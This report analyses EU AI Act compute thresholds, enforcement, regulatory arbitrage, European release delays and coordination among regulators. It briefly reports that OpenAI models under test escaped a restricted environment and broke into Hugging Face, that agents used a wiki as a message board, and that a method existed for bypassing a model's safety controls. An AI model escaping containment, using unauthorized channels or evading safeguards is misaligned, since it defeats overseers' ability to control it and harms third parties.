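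American state laws are stricter than the EU's rules in some respects. California and New York require a report within 24 hours if a model creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU's code of practice, which spells out the Act's duties, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation, while the European code excuses a provider that has a similar model already considered safe or that can't find qualified evaluators.

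### The incentive to stay under a line

A threshold gives a developer a reason to stop just short of it. In the EU, the developer of a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations has a few basic duties, while the developer of a slightly larger one has the full set. That reason is probably weak for the leading laboratories. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about twice the EU's threshold, so a company that stayed below it now would give its rivals a large advantage. The leaders also already do much of what the EU requires. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that the companies' own safety frameworks largely matched the European code.

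Smaller developers training models near 10^25 operations have more to gain from avoiding regulation. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 paired 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs, and 10^25 with $10 million. If evaluating and documenting a model cost $3 million, a hypothetical figure, it would add 3% to the cost of the larger training run and 30% to that of the smaller one.

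A developer that stays below the computing-power threshold hasn't necessarily engaged in arbitrage. If its model is less capable as a result, the threshold has worked as lawmakers intended. If the model is just as capable with less computation, the developer has avoided the duties without changing the product much, but developers want to use less computation anyway because chips are expensive. The motive would be very hard to establish from the model alone.

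A cluster of models just below 10^25 operations, released after August 2025, would be better evidence of regulatory arbitrage. Nobody seems to have found one, but the available data could hardly show it. Outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of two or more, so they can't distinguish a model at 9 × 10^24 from one at 1.5 × 10^25. The authorities have a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those about compute.

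*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the duties apply to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so a developer can't avoid them by relocating. A developer that objects to the lower European threshold can release its model there late or not at all.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. If the amount needed for a given level of ability halved every year, matching a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, an eighth of the EU's threshold. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was competitive with leading American models when it appeared in January 2025, though outside estimates put the training of DeepSeek-V3,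 the model it was built on, at about 3 × 10^24 operations.

Developers now also use computation after training to improve a model's answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the same model can do much better with more computation for each answer. A count of training computation alone leaves out this later use.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he objected that focusing on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. New York's legislators tried to address this problem in an early version of the RAISE Act by covering distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, but they later removed the provision. CSIS thinks they probably realised that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the wording would miss.

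A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models will cross 10^25 operations, and their makers will have to meet obligations that lawmakers wrote for the most capable models. Over time, the threshold becomes too strict for some models and too lenient for others, and raising it to fix the first problem makes the second worse.

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they offer an easy first step in choosing which models to examine. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, but the provider must comply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

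Unlike the American states, the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results, and how many businesses and people use it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. California's legislators considered but dropped a weaker provision that would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, though covering them would have required a new law.

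Designation weakens the incentive to stay under the threshold, because the Commission may still designate a strong model with millions of users. The deterrent depends on whether the Commission can spot such models. The evaluation unit of its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced any designations so far.

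Neither the threshold nor designation settles what happens to models that a developer never releases. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It was unclear how enforcement would apply to the breach, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by counting a model's life from the start of its large training run, so the duties can extend back to development once a provider sells the model. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own use has a stronger argument that it has no duties, however much computation it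 used.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models only broadly, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the safety and security chapter says a provider must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently.

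Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions more than 180 signatories, but they signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

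The code is voluntary and the Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs, so refusing to sign is neither a breach nor arbitrage. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed or to comply with the code's three chapters by other means. Meta has the same obligations as before but gave up a ready-made way of showing that it meets them.

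Notifications would be more informative than signatures because they show which models developers themselves place above the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but no count of notifications seems to be public. Epoch's estimates suggest there should be at least eighteen, if all the models it puts above the threshold are on sale in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

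The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. It can now demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A misleading answer to a request for information is enough to incur a fine. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission normally holds talks with a provider before ordering it to act, and the provider can offer commitments, which then become binding.

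The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a training-data summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but the Commission had not confirmed this. Cornelißen reports that most requests went to companies without regular informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission says it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

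In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Days later a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed. It had announced no fines or restrictions, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted.

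The Commission began by asking questions, and four months is too short a time to judge the threat of a fine. A developer deciding in late 2026 whether to train a model above the computing-power threshold therefore still has little idea what a breach would cost.

### Missing training-data summaries

The clearest evidence of how developers treat the rules comes from training-data summaries. In August 2026, AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The group reported finding 39 public summaries and judged that 20 models lacked one. It left out older models, which have until August 2027 to publish theirs. It gave the 38 summaries it assessed an average grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many developers named Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without saying which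 version they had used, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves.

The two totals can't be combined into a compliance rate, because one summary may cover a whole family of models. OpenAI, for example, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be allowed if Sol is only a modified version of Luna. Some of the 20 may also be wrong, because the researchers found several summaries almost by accident, on pages far from the model's other documentation, and could have missed others.

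A developer that owes a summary and doesn't publish one is breaking the law, whereas arbitrage would mean arranging the model or its release so that no summary was due. Keeping a model below the systemic-risk compute threshold doesn't remove the duty to publish a summary, which starts at around 10^23 operations. The missing summaries therefore suggest that some developers ignored the rule or disagreed about what it covered. They don't show whether anyone trained a smaller model to avoid the systemic-risk tier.

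AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others had released capable models, many of which anyone can download. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for openly licensed models, but not the duty to publish this summary. A developer with few European sales or staff may reasonably expect the EU to struggle to collect a fine. Without changing its model, label or location, it gains an advantage over competitors that comply.

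## Which AI models reached Europe late, and why

A developer that objects to Europe's rules can release its model there late or not at all. American companies have done both, mostly with consumer apps and models that handle images or sound. The main obstacle seems to have been privacy law, which does not sort AI models into risk tiers.

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute founded at Oxford University. The study covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and examines whether each reached Europe later than the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

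The most capable models rarely reached Europe late. GovAI identified the leading model at each point in time using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. None of these models was delayed in the UK. In the EU, the only delay was 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. High-risk medical implants, by contrast, reached American patients a median of five years after they were approved abroad.

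GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases. It seems to have counted the EU and the UK separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, so a model that was late in both would appear twice. Companies also tend to release several sizes of a model on one day. If each size counts as a release, a single decision can add several cases, and Meta's 26% may reflect only a handful of decisions. The study covers only four companies, all American, and leaves out Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers.

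### How the researchers assigned causes

GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three are unaccounted for. If the causes split the same way in both markets, regulation was the main reason for delaying or withholding about 9% of releases in the EU and 6% in the UK. Markeviciute's coverage, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, went further and blamed data protection rules for the whole 11%.

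The researchers worked from public sources and call their attributions tentative. These sources could lead them to overstate or understate the role of regulation. A company that is short of chips may prefer to blame a regulator, and a company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it whatever the real cause. But a company in private talks with a privacy regulator may announce only that its product is "coming soon", which makes a regulatory delay look like an ordinary one. Overstatement is probably more common, because Meta, the company that complained most loudly about European rules, also wanted them changed.

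Comparing the EU with the UK avoids some of this problem, because release dates don't depend on what companies say about them. Britain kept the EU's data protection law with few changes when it left, so the two markets had similar rules but different regulators. GovAI thinks the EU's regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. That fits the gap between 11% and 7%, but the gap could also arise because a British launch needs no translation and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest technology platforms, doesn't apply in Britain.

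### What privacy law has to do with a language model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for any use of personal data. Text and pictures from the web contain a lot of personal data, and a developer can't ask everyone in them for consent. Developers usually argue instead that they have a legitimate interest in the data that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. For years it was unclear whether training a language model would pass that test.

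Breaking the GDPR can be expensive, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with up to 3% for breaches of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Regulators had also shown that they would act. Italy's privacy authority stopped ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023. Google postponed its chatbot Bard the same year after Ireland's Data Protection Commission expressed concerns, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. GovAI found higher barriers for products that use images, audio or live video, possibly because faces and voices identify people more directly than text does.

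GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection law, caused delays. This does not rule out future delays from the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the eight years studied, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers.

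### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. European companies could use it immediately through the API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. The public in the EU couldn't use it on Anthropic's own site until mid-May, because Anthropic had not yet opened the site to them for any model.

Anthropic's website and its API offered the same model, so a rule aimed at the model itself, such as a compute threshold, would have delayed both. Privacy law treats them differently. Anthropic decides how to handle what people type on its own site and is directly answerable for it, while a business that uses the API takes on much of that responsibility towards its own customers. The dates alone can't rule out that Anthropic also needed time to set up payments and support in a new market.

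### Meta's multimodal models

In May 2024 Meta began notifying Europeans that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they filled in an objection form. It paused the plan after Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected. Weeks later, according to Axios' *Meta won't bring future multimodal AI models to EU*, the company said it would not release its next multimodal model or later ones in the EU. These models handle images and other media as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* notes that Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, which has a similar data protection law.

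Meta released the models that September as part of the Llama 3.2 family, but its licence barred individuals living in the EU and companies based there from using them. Europeans could still use products that other companies built on them. Meta released the family's text-only models in the EU as usual.

Meta had already released a larger model in the EU than the ones it withheld. Llama 3.1 405B, a text model released in July 2024, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The duties attached to that threshold were still a year away, so the release doesn't show how Meta would respond to them, but it does suggest that Meta was more worried about images and the data behind them than about the size of the model.

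### Video and voice

OpenAI's Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, launched in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported in January that it was still unavailable in the EU and the UK, and blamed European regulation for this and for delays to Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and other products. Sora reached both markets at the end of February.

The AI Act can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply in Britain. Data protection law applies in both places and could explain the delay. So could a lack of computing power, since OpenAI had to close sign-ups shortly after the launch because of demand. A researcher who had to name one main cause would be guessing. (Sora is a video generator, so it is probably not among GovAI's 375 language models.)

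The AI Act is more likely to have delayed ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, and CEPA describes uncertainty about whether it allows models that can recognise emotion from speech. But OpenAI brought the feature to the EU in October 2024, about a month after its wide release elsewhere and more than three months before the ban took effect, so any concern about the ban delayed the release only briefly.

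### The survey of small technology firms

ACT | The App Association, a trade group that Apple helps to fund, commissioned the polling company TechnoMetrica to survey more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, the UK and the United States. Six in ten of the European and British firms reported delayed access to the most advanced AI models, a much higher figure than GovAI's.

That figure and GovAI's 11% could both be right, because GovAI measured the share of releases that came late, while ACT measured the share of firms that had experienced a delay. If each firm follows eight releases, and each release has an 11% chance of being late, the chance that a firm experiences at least one late release is 1 − 0.89^8, or about 61%.

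The survey has other weaknesses. Firms reported their own experience, and nobody checked it against release dates. The only delayed products the report names are Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices, and iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a computer and is not an AI model. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for holding back Apple Intelligence, so some respondents may have had competition law in mind. Among American developers, 44% also said regulation had delayed product launches, compared with 58% of the European and British developers.

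The survey's estimate of what delay costs contains a mistake. ACT calculates that a European firm loses $313,000 in savings if it gets a model a year late. It starts with a typical firm's operating expenses of $1.75 million and multiplies them by four numbers:

- the share of firms that save money by using AI (85%);
- the share that face delays (60%);
- the share of savings that depend on the delayed models, which it assumes to be 50%;
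- the share of lost savings that firms can't recover with workarounds (70%).

The calculation treats the proportion of firms that save money as if it were the proportion of costs they save. In the same survey, the median saving among European and British firms was 8.9%. Multiplying by that as well reduces the loss to about $28,000 for a year's delay and about $7,000 for a three-month delay.

### A political point, or prudence

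According to CEPA, many European policymakers believe American companies slow their launches to make a political point and undermine the new rules. The companies say they are only being cautious about unclear laws.

The policymakers have some grounds for suspicion. In September 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU and drafted an open letter calling for changes to privacy law. More than 50 companies signed the letter, including Ericsson and Spotify. It warned that Europeans might not get technology that the rest of the world was building on. Withholding its own models made Meta's warning more believable.

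But the legal risk was real, since the Irish commission had stopped Meta's plan only months before. A company that withholds a product also loses European users to its competitors. The comparison with Britain doesn't help much to separate the two motives, because a company that feared EU regulators and one that wanted to pressure them would both have launched in Britain first.

GovAI found that none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. Lawmakers were negotiating changes to the AI Act at the time, so refusing to launch a model might have influenced them. The lack of delays counts against the idea that companies routinely use them for lobbying, although Meta may still have had mixed motives in 2024.

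Vera Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, accepted that products might arrive a month or two, or half a year, later than elsewhere so that Europe could be sure of them. The waits for Claude 3 Opus, Sora and Advanced Voice Mode fell within that range, but the wait for Meta's multimodal models did not.

### Why the delays stopped

GovAI suggests two reasons for the decline. The companies became commercial businesses with experienced compliance staff and more to gain from selling everywhere, and regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted that a legitimate interest could justify training an AI model under certain conditions. In May 2025 Meta resumed its plan to train on Europeans' public posts.

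Another reason may be that some of the most sensitive models are no longer released publicly, so they can't be counted as late. OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos only to selected organisations. A European hospital or bank that is not selected goes without the model, but a comparison of public launch dates doesn't show this.

Markeviciute describes a separate proposal, before the European Parliament in mid-2026, to make the EU's privacy rules easier for AI developers to satisfy. The EU was also reviewing its copyright rules for AI, which could become a new obstacle if it applies them rigidly.

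### American export controls

In June 2026 a US government order interrupted European access to two leading models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 the government directed the company to bar foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system on which Fable 5 is built. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method for getting around Fable 5's safety controls.

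Anthropic ran the models on a shared cloud service, where separating users by nationality would have been impractical, so it switched the models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the directive as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips and other hardware. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the American law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

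The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models.

GovAI's measure would not count this episode as a European delay, because Americans lost access to the models too. Its researchers still conclude that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. One episode of less than three weeks is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it does show that a country can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its own laws. A developer could not have avoided the order by changing how it classified or described the model.

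### Releases since August 2026

Muse, a Meta agent that carries out tasks such as booking trips and finding gifts, is the clearest late arrival in the EU since enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI began. It launched in the United States on September 8, in Britain in late November and in the EU on December 7, according to *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026). Meta's announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026), is also dated December 7.

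The EU therefore waited 90 days, but Britain, which the AI Act doesn't cover, waited about 76. The Act can explain at most the last two weeks of the EU's delay, unless Meta was preparing both launches together. Privacy law may have delayed both launches, since the agent acts on people's personal requests and works inside WhatsApp. A commercial reason is just as plausible, because an agent that shops and books travel is more useful once local businesses are connected to it, and Meta was still adding European partners when the agent launched.

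One case isn't enough to tell whether enforcement has brought the delays back. Other developers responded by complying. When enforcement began, AIAL noted that many more providers had published the training-data summaries the Act requires.

### Whether any developer chose a lower tier

None of these releases shows a developer choosing a lower risk tier for its model. The GDPR, the main obstacle, has no lighter class that a language model could qualify for. The AI Act does have tiers, but its duties began to apply too late to affect most of the releases in GovAI's study.

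Two cases come close to regulatory arbitrage. Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus to European customers through its API before opening its own site to them, which put it in a role with lighter privacy duties. That looks like normal practice, however, since Anthropic sold the API everywhere and did not design it for Europe. Meta sold its smart glasses in Europe without their AI features, and offered text-only models where it withheld the multimodal ones. It avoided the rules by giving Europeans less capable products rather than by relabelling the same ones.

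More than a third of the European and British developers in ACT's survey said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules. Some may have been aiming for a lower risk tier, for example by taking out a function that ranks job applicants. The published results don't separate the AI Act from privacy law or competition law, so they don't show how many. A useful follow-up would ask each developer which feature it removed, which rule it was complying with, and whether the American version kept the feature.

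Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. If this is right, a developer has less to gain from withholding its most capable model than from selling it in Europe and meeting the duties there.

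## Coordination among AI regulators, measured against the device record

The AI Act applies to developers wherever they are based, but a developer may still have some choice over who applies the Act to its product, as device makers did when they picked a certifier. The device record suggests judging each form of coordination among AI regulators by whom it binds and whether a firm can choose its own assessor.

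### Supervisors, assessors and standards in the EU

Developers have the least choice of regulator for general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises these models for the whole EU, so a developer cannot seek a more lenient regulator in another member state. With some exceptions, the 2026 amendments also put the Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If Google sold a hiring tool that ran on Gemini, Google would answer to the AI Office, while a start-up selling a similar tool on the same model would answer to national authorities.

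The nearest device equivalent is the FDA, though unlike the FDA the AI Office approves nothing in advance.

National authorities police most other high-risk systems. A company gains little by settling in a lenient country, because the authority in any country where it sells can act against the product. If governments disagree about action against a product, the Commission decides for the whole EU.

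Notified bodies have a small role in the AI Act. Outside regulated products such as medical devices, only biometric systems like remote facial recognition can require assessment by one.

The AI Act's rules for notified bodies are weaker than the ones device regulators adopted after the fake hip investigation. A government that designates an AI notified body has to tell the Commission and the other member states, which have up to two months to object. For devices, a team of foreign experts must visit the body first, but the AI Act doesn't require this. AI notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse, but a developer that expects a refusal can withdraw its application and apply elsewhere without disclosing the withdrawal. Device law closed that gap in 2017. Developers of biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use can't choose their assessor, because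 the AI Act has a public authority carry out the assessment.

Technical standards determine whether a biometrics company needs outside review by a notified body. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. It can then assess itself, as Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. Until the standards exist, the company has to go to a notified body, so their delay forces some companies into outside review that they will later be able to avoid.

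### Choosing a regulatory sandbox

Firms can choose among regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Each EU member state must offer one, alone or with other countries. CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, reports that the deadline for doing so moved from August 2026 to August 2027 and that the AI Office may now run a sandbox for the whole EU.

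Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, expects firms to practise "sandbox arbitrage" because the Act leaves much of the sandboxes' design to governments, which want to attract AI companies. If one sandbox gets a reputation for being friendly to the industry, developers would apply there. Two sandboxes could also interpret the same provision differently, so a developer could choose the country whose interpretation it preferred.

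The company leaves the sandbox with an exit report on what it tested and what the regulator learned. Authorities and notified bodies must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their own assessments within reason, although the report is not a certificate. If the company follows its agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it also avoids fines under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, but people it harms can still sue.

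Ahern doubts that many firms will want to join a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox generally can't relax the law, and applicants have to show their trade secrets to officials who may be dealing with their competitors. The regulator can also halt the tests if it finds a serious risk. A developer that is far from complying has good reason to stay out and assess itself, which is the normal route for hiring software. So the firms most likely to seek a lenient regulator may prefer to avoid dealing with regulators.

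Ahern's warning is a prediction. When Ahern surveyed the member states in June 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running under the Act and 16 countries had published no detailed plans, so firms had few options. Spain admitted 12 of 44 applicants, including a tool that checks job applications against the job's requirements, much like the ranking program described earlier.

The Act tells the Commission to set common rules for entering, operating and exiting the sandboxes. Ahern also wants the AI Board, where all member states have a seat, to make the sandboxes share what they learn. But the Act also requires that taking part have the same legal effect across the EU. This could encourage companies to shop for the easiest sandbox, since its exit report would count as much as one from the strictest. The CE mark created the same problem. To avoid it, the common rules would have to specify how thoroughly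 a sandbox tests a product, as well as the format of the paperwork.

Encouragingly, sandbox officials don't depend on clients' fees as device certifiers do, because small firms generally enter for free. Firms may also favour a country for good reasons, such as Luxembourg's plan for a single point of contact, so many applications there would be no better evidence of arbitrage than launch order was for devices. Exit reports on similar products from two countries would be more useful.

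### Treaties, reports and safety institutes

None of the main arrangements between countries binds a developer directly.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Nearest device arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Governments that ratify it | Southeast Asia's device treaty, but without risk classes |
| G7 reporting framework | Nobody, since companies volunteer | The certifiers' code of conduct while it was voluntary |
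| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that choose certification | The audit of a device maker's quality system |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nobody | The IMDRF, the voluntary forum of device regulators |

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must apply its principles to their own authorities' use of AI, but for private companies they can instead take other measures they consider appropriate. The convention might ensure that a country has some AI rules, but it can't make two countries' risk tiers match.

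Under the G7 framework, AI companies answer a common questionnaire on how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Microsoft's answers, in which the company admitted "numerous limitations" in current ways of evaluating AI. The admission is useful, but a questionnaire gives companies little reason to change what they do. Voluntary promises have a poor record. CSIS cites a watchdog that graded companies on the safety commitments they made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading laboratories got a C or worse.

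ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), it requires a policy, objectives such as fairness, assessments of the effects on people, and records. The company decides what fairness means and how to measure it, so two certified companies could protect job applicants very differently. The standard could still support a shared audit, because a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. But companies choose and pay those certifiers, and certification does not automatically count towards compliance with the AI Act.

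Standards can be very specific. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for chatbots and similar services that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. They add that nobody knows how these limits affect the models' quality and cost.

Britain, the United States and several other countries have government institutes that test advanced models, and the institutes formed a network in 2024. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share their standards for testing and risk management and their definitions of an AI incident. One reason is to avoid "regulatory havens", countries with weak safety standards where developers might relocate. Thurnherr is warier of sharing detailed test methods, which could help someone misuse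 a model, and would withhold the results of tests on unreleased models, because a leak could damage companies' trust in the institutes.

The argument about havens is the weakest part of the case for coordination. A company gains little by moving when the law applies wherever its product is sold, and an institute that doesn't license models has no approval to give. The argument that shared methods would save companies from running different tests for each country is more convincing. Thurnherr would withhold the results that matter most when companies shop for a lenient regulator. A European device certifier has to tell other certifiers about a refusal, but a safety institute that found a dangerous flaw before release might not tell any other country.

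The institutes also depend on the companies' consent. CSIS reports that the American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In June 2026 the White House considered making such testing compulsory but settled on a voluntary scheme.

### Accepting another regime's rules

Device regulators often rely on one another's decisions, and California's SB 53 has a clause of this kind. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting serious incidents are at least as strict as California's. This requirement avoids reliance on laxer rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and breaking that standard counts as breaking the state law. But the clause covers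 only incident reports, so a large developer would still have to publish its safety framework under state law.

Similarly, the AI Act lets a body outside the EU do a notified body's work if its country has an agreement with the EU. The device part of the EU's 1998 agreement with the United States stalled over which assessors to trust, so agreements on AI assessors may take a while.

Federal pre-emption would go further and displace state laws. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CSIS says the pre-emption would cover state laws on AI development. In exchange, the draft would set federal duties much like those states had already written.

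President Trump's December 2025 order, the basis for the Justice Department's challenge to Colorado, also threatened to restrict federal funding for states with burdensome AI laws. EPIC, the privacy group that criticised Colorado's repeal, has contested each federal move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress has not passed a pre-emption law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, though a federal standard and closer ties with Europe could follow.

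State rules for the most capable models are already fairly uniform. New York rewrote its law to use California's thresholds, and a Massachusetts bill copies them. CSIS attributes the similarity between the American laws and the European code to the same companies, researchers and campaign groups taking part in each debate. This informal copying has so far aligned the rules more than any treaty has. Federal pre-emption would therefore remove only small differences among the states, and would widen the gap between the United States and the EU if Congress set no duties of its own.

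### Letting firms choose a licensed regulator

Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets", which are meant to let firms choose their regulator safely. A government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators. Each company must buy the services of one. The regulators decide how to achieve the results and compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will draw investment into tools for supervising AI, which they think governments can't build quickly enough.

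The same private regulator could work in many countries. In one example, seven private regulators check facial recognition software, some by auditing training data, some by testing the results and one by convening juries. One country licenses all seven, and another licenses all but the one that uses juries. A company picks a regulator that its target markets accept, so it faces one system of checks while each country keeps its own goals.

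Hadfield and Clark propose government oversight of the private regulators to prevent regulator shopping. A government would test a regulator's methods before licensing it, then audit random samples of its clients' work and restrict or revoke the licence if results were poor. It might also cap each regulator's market share and make switching easy. Competitors would have a reason to report cheating, and officials would have to watch five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. Hadfield and Clark concede that this fails if governments don't invest in oversight, citing as examples the credit-rating agencies before 2008 and the American aviation regulator before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

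Europe's device certifiers are a closer precedent. Governments could withdraw their designations too, but the lenient certifiers were not exposed until reporters sought approval for a fake hip implant.

The proposal would improve on the old device system by limiting a lenient country's licence to that country, whereas a device certificate from any notified body gave access to every market. But Hadfield and Clark suggest that poorer countries could rely on richer ones' oversight, and that governments could recognise one another's tests. Either arrangement would bring back some of the old weakness, because one country's lenient decisions could again take effect in others.

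Measuring results is harder than the proposal implies. Suppose each private regulator has 20 clients, and each client has a 1% chance a year of causing a serious incident under a careful regulator and a 3% chance under a lax one. A lax regulator would have a 54% chance of getting through its first year without an incident (0.97^20). If the government revoked licences after the first incident, 45% of careful regulators would lose theirs within three years, while 16% of lax ones would keep theirs.

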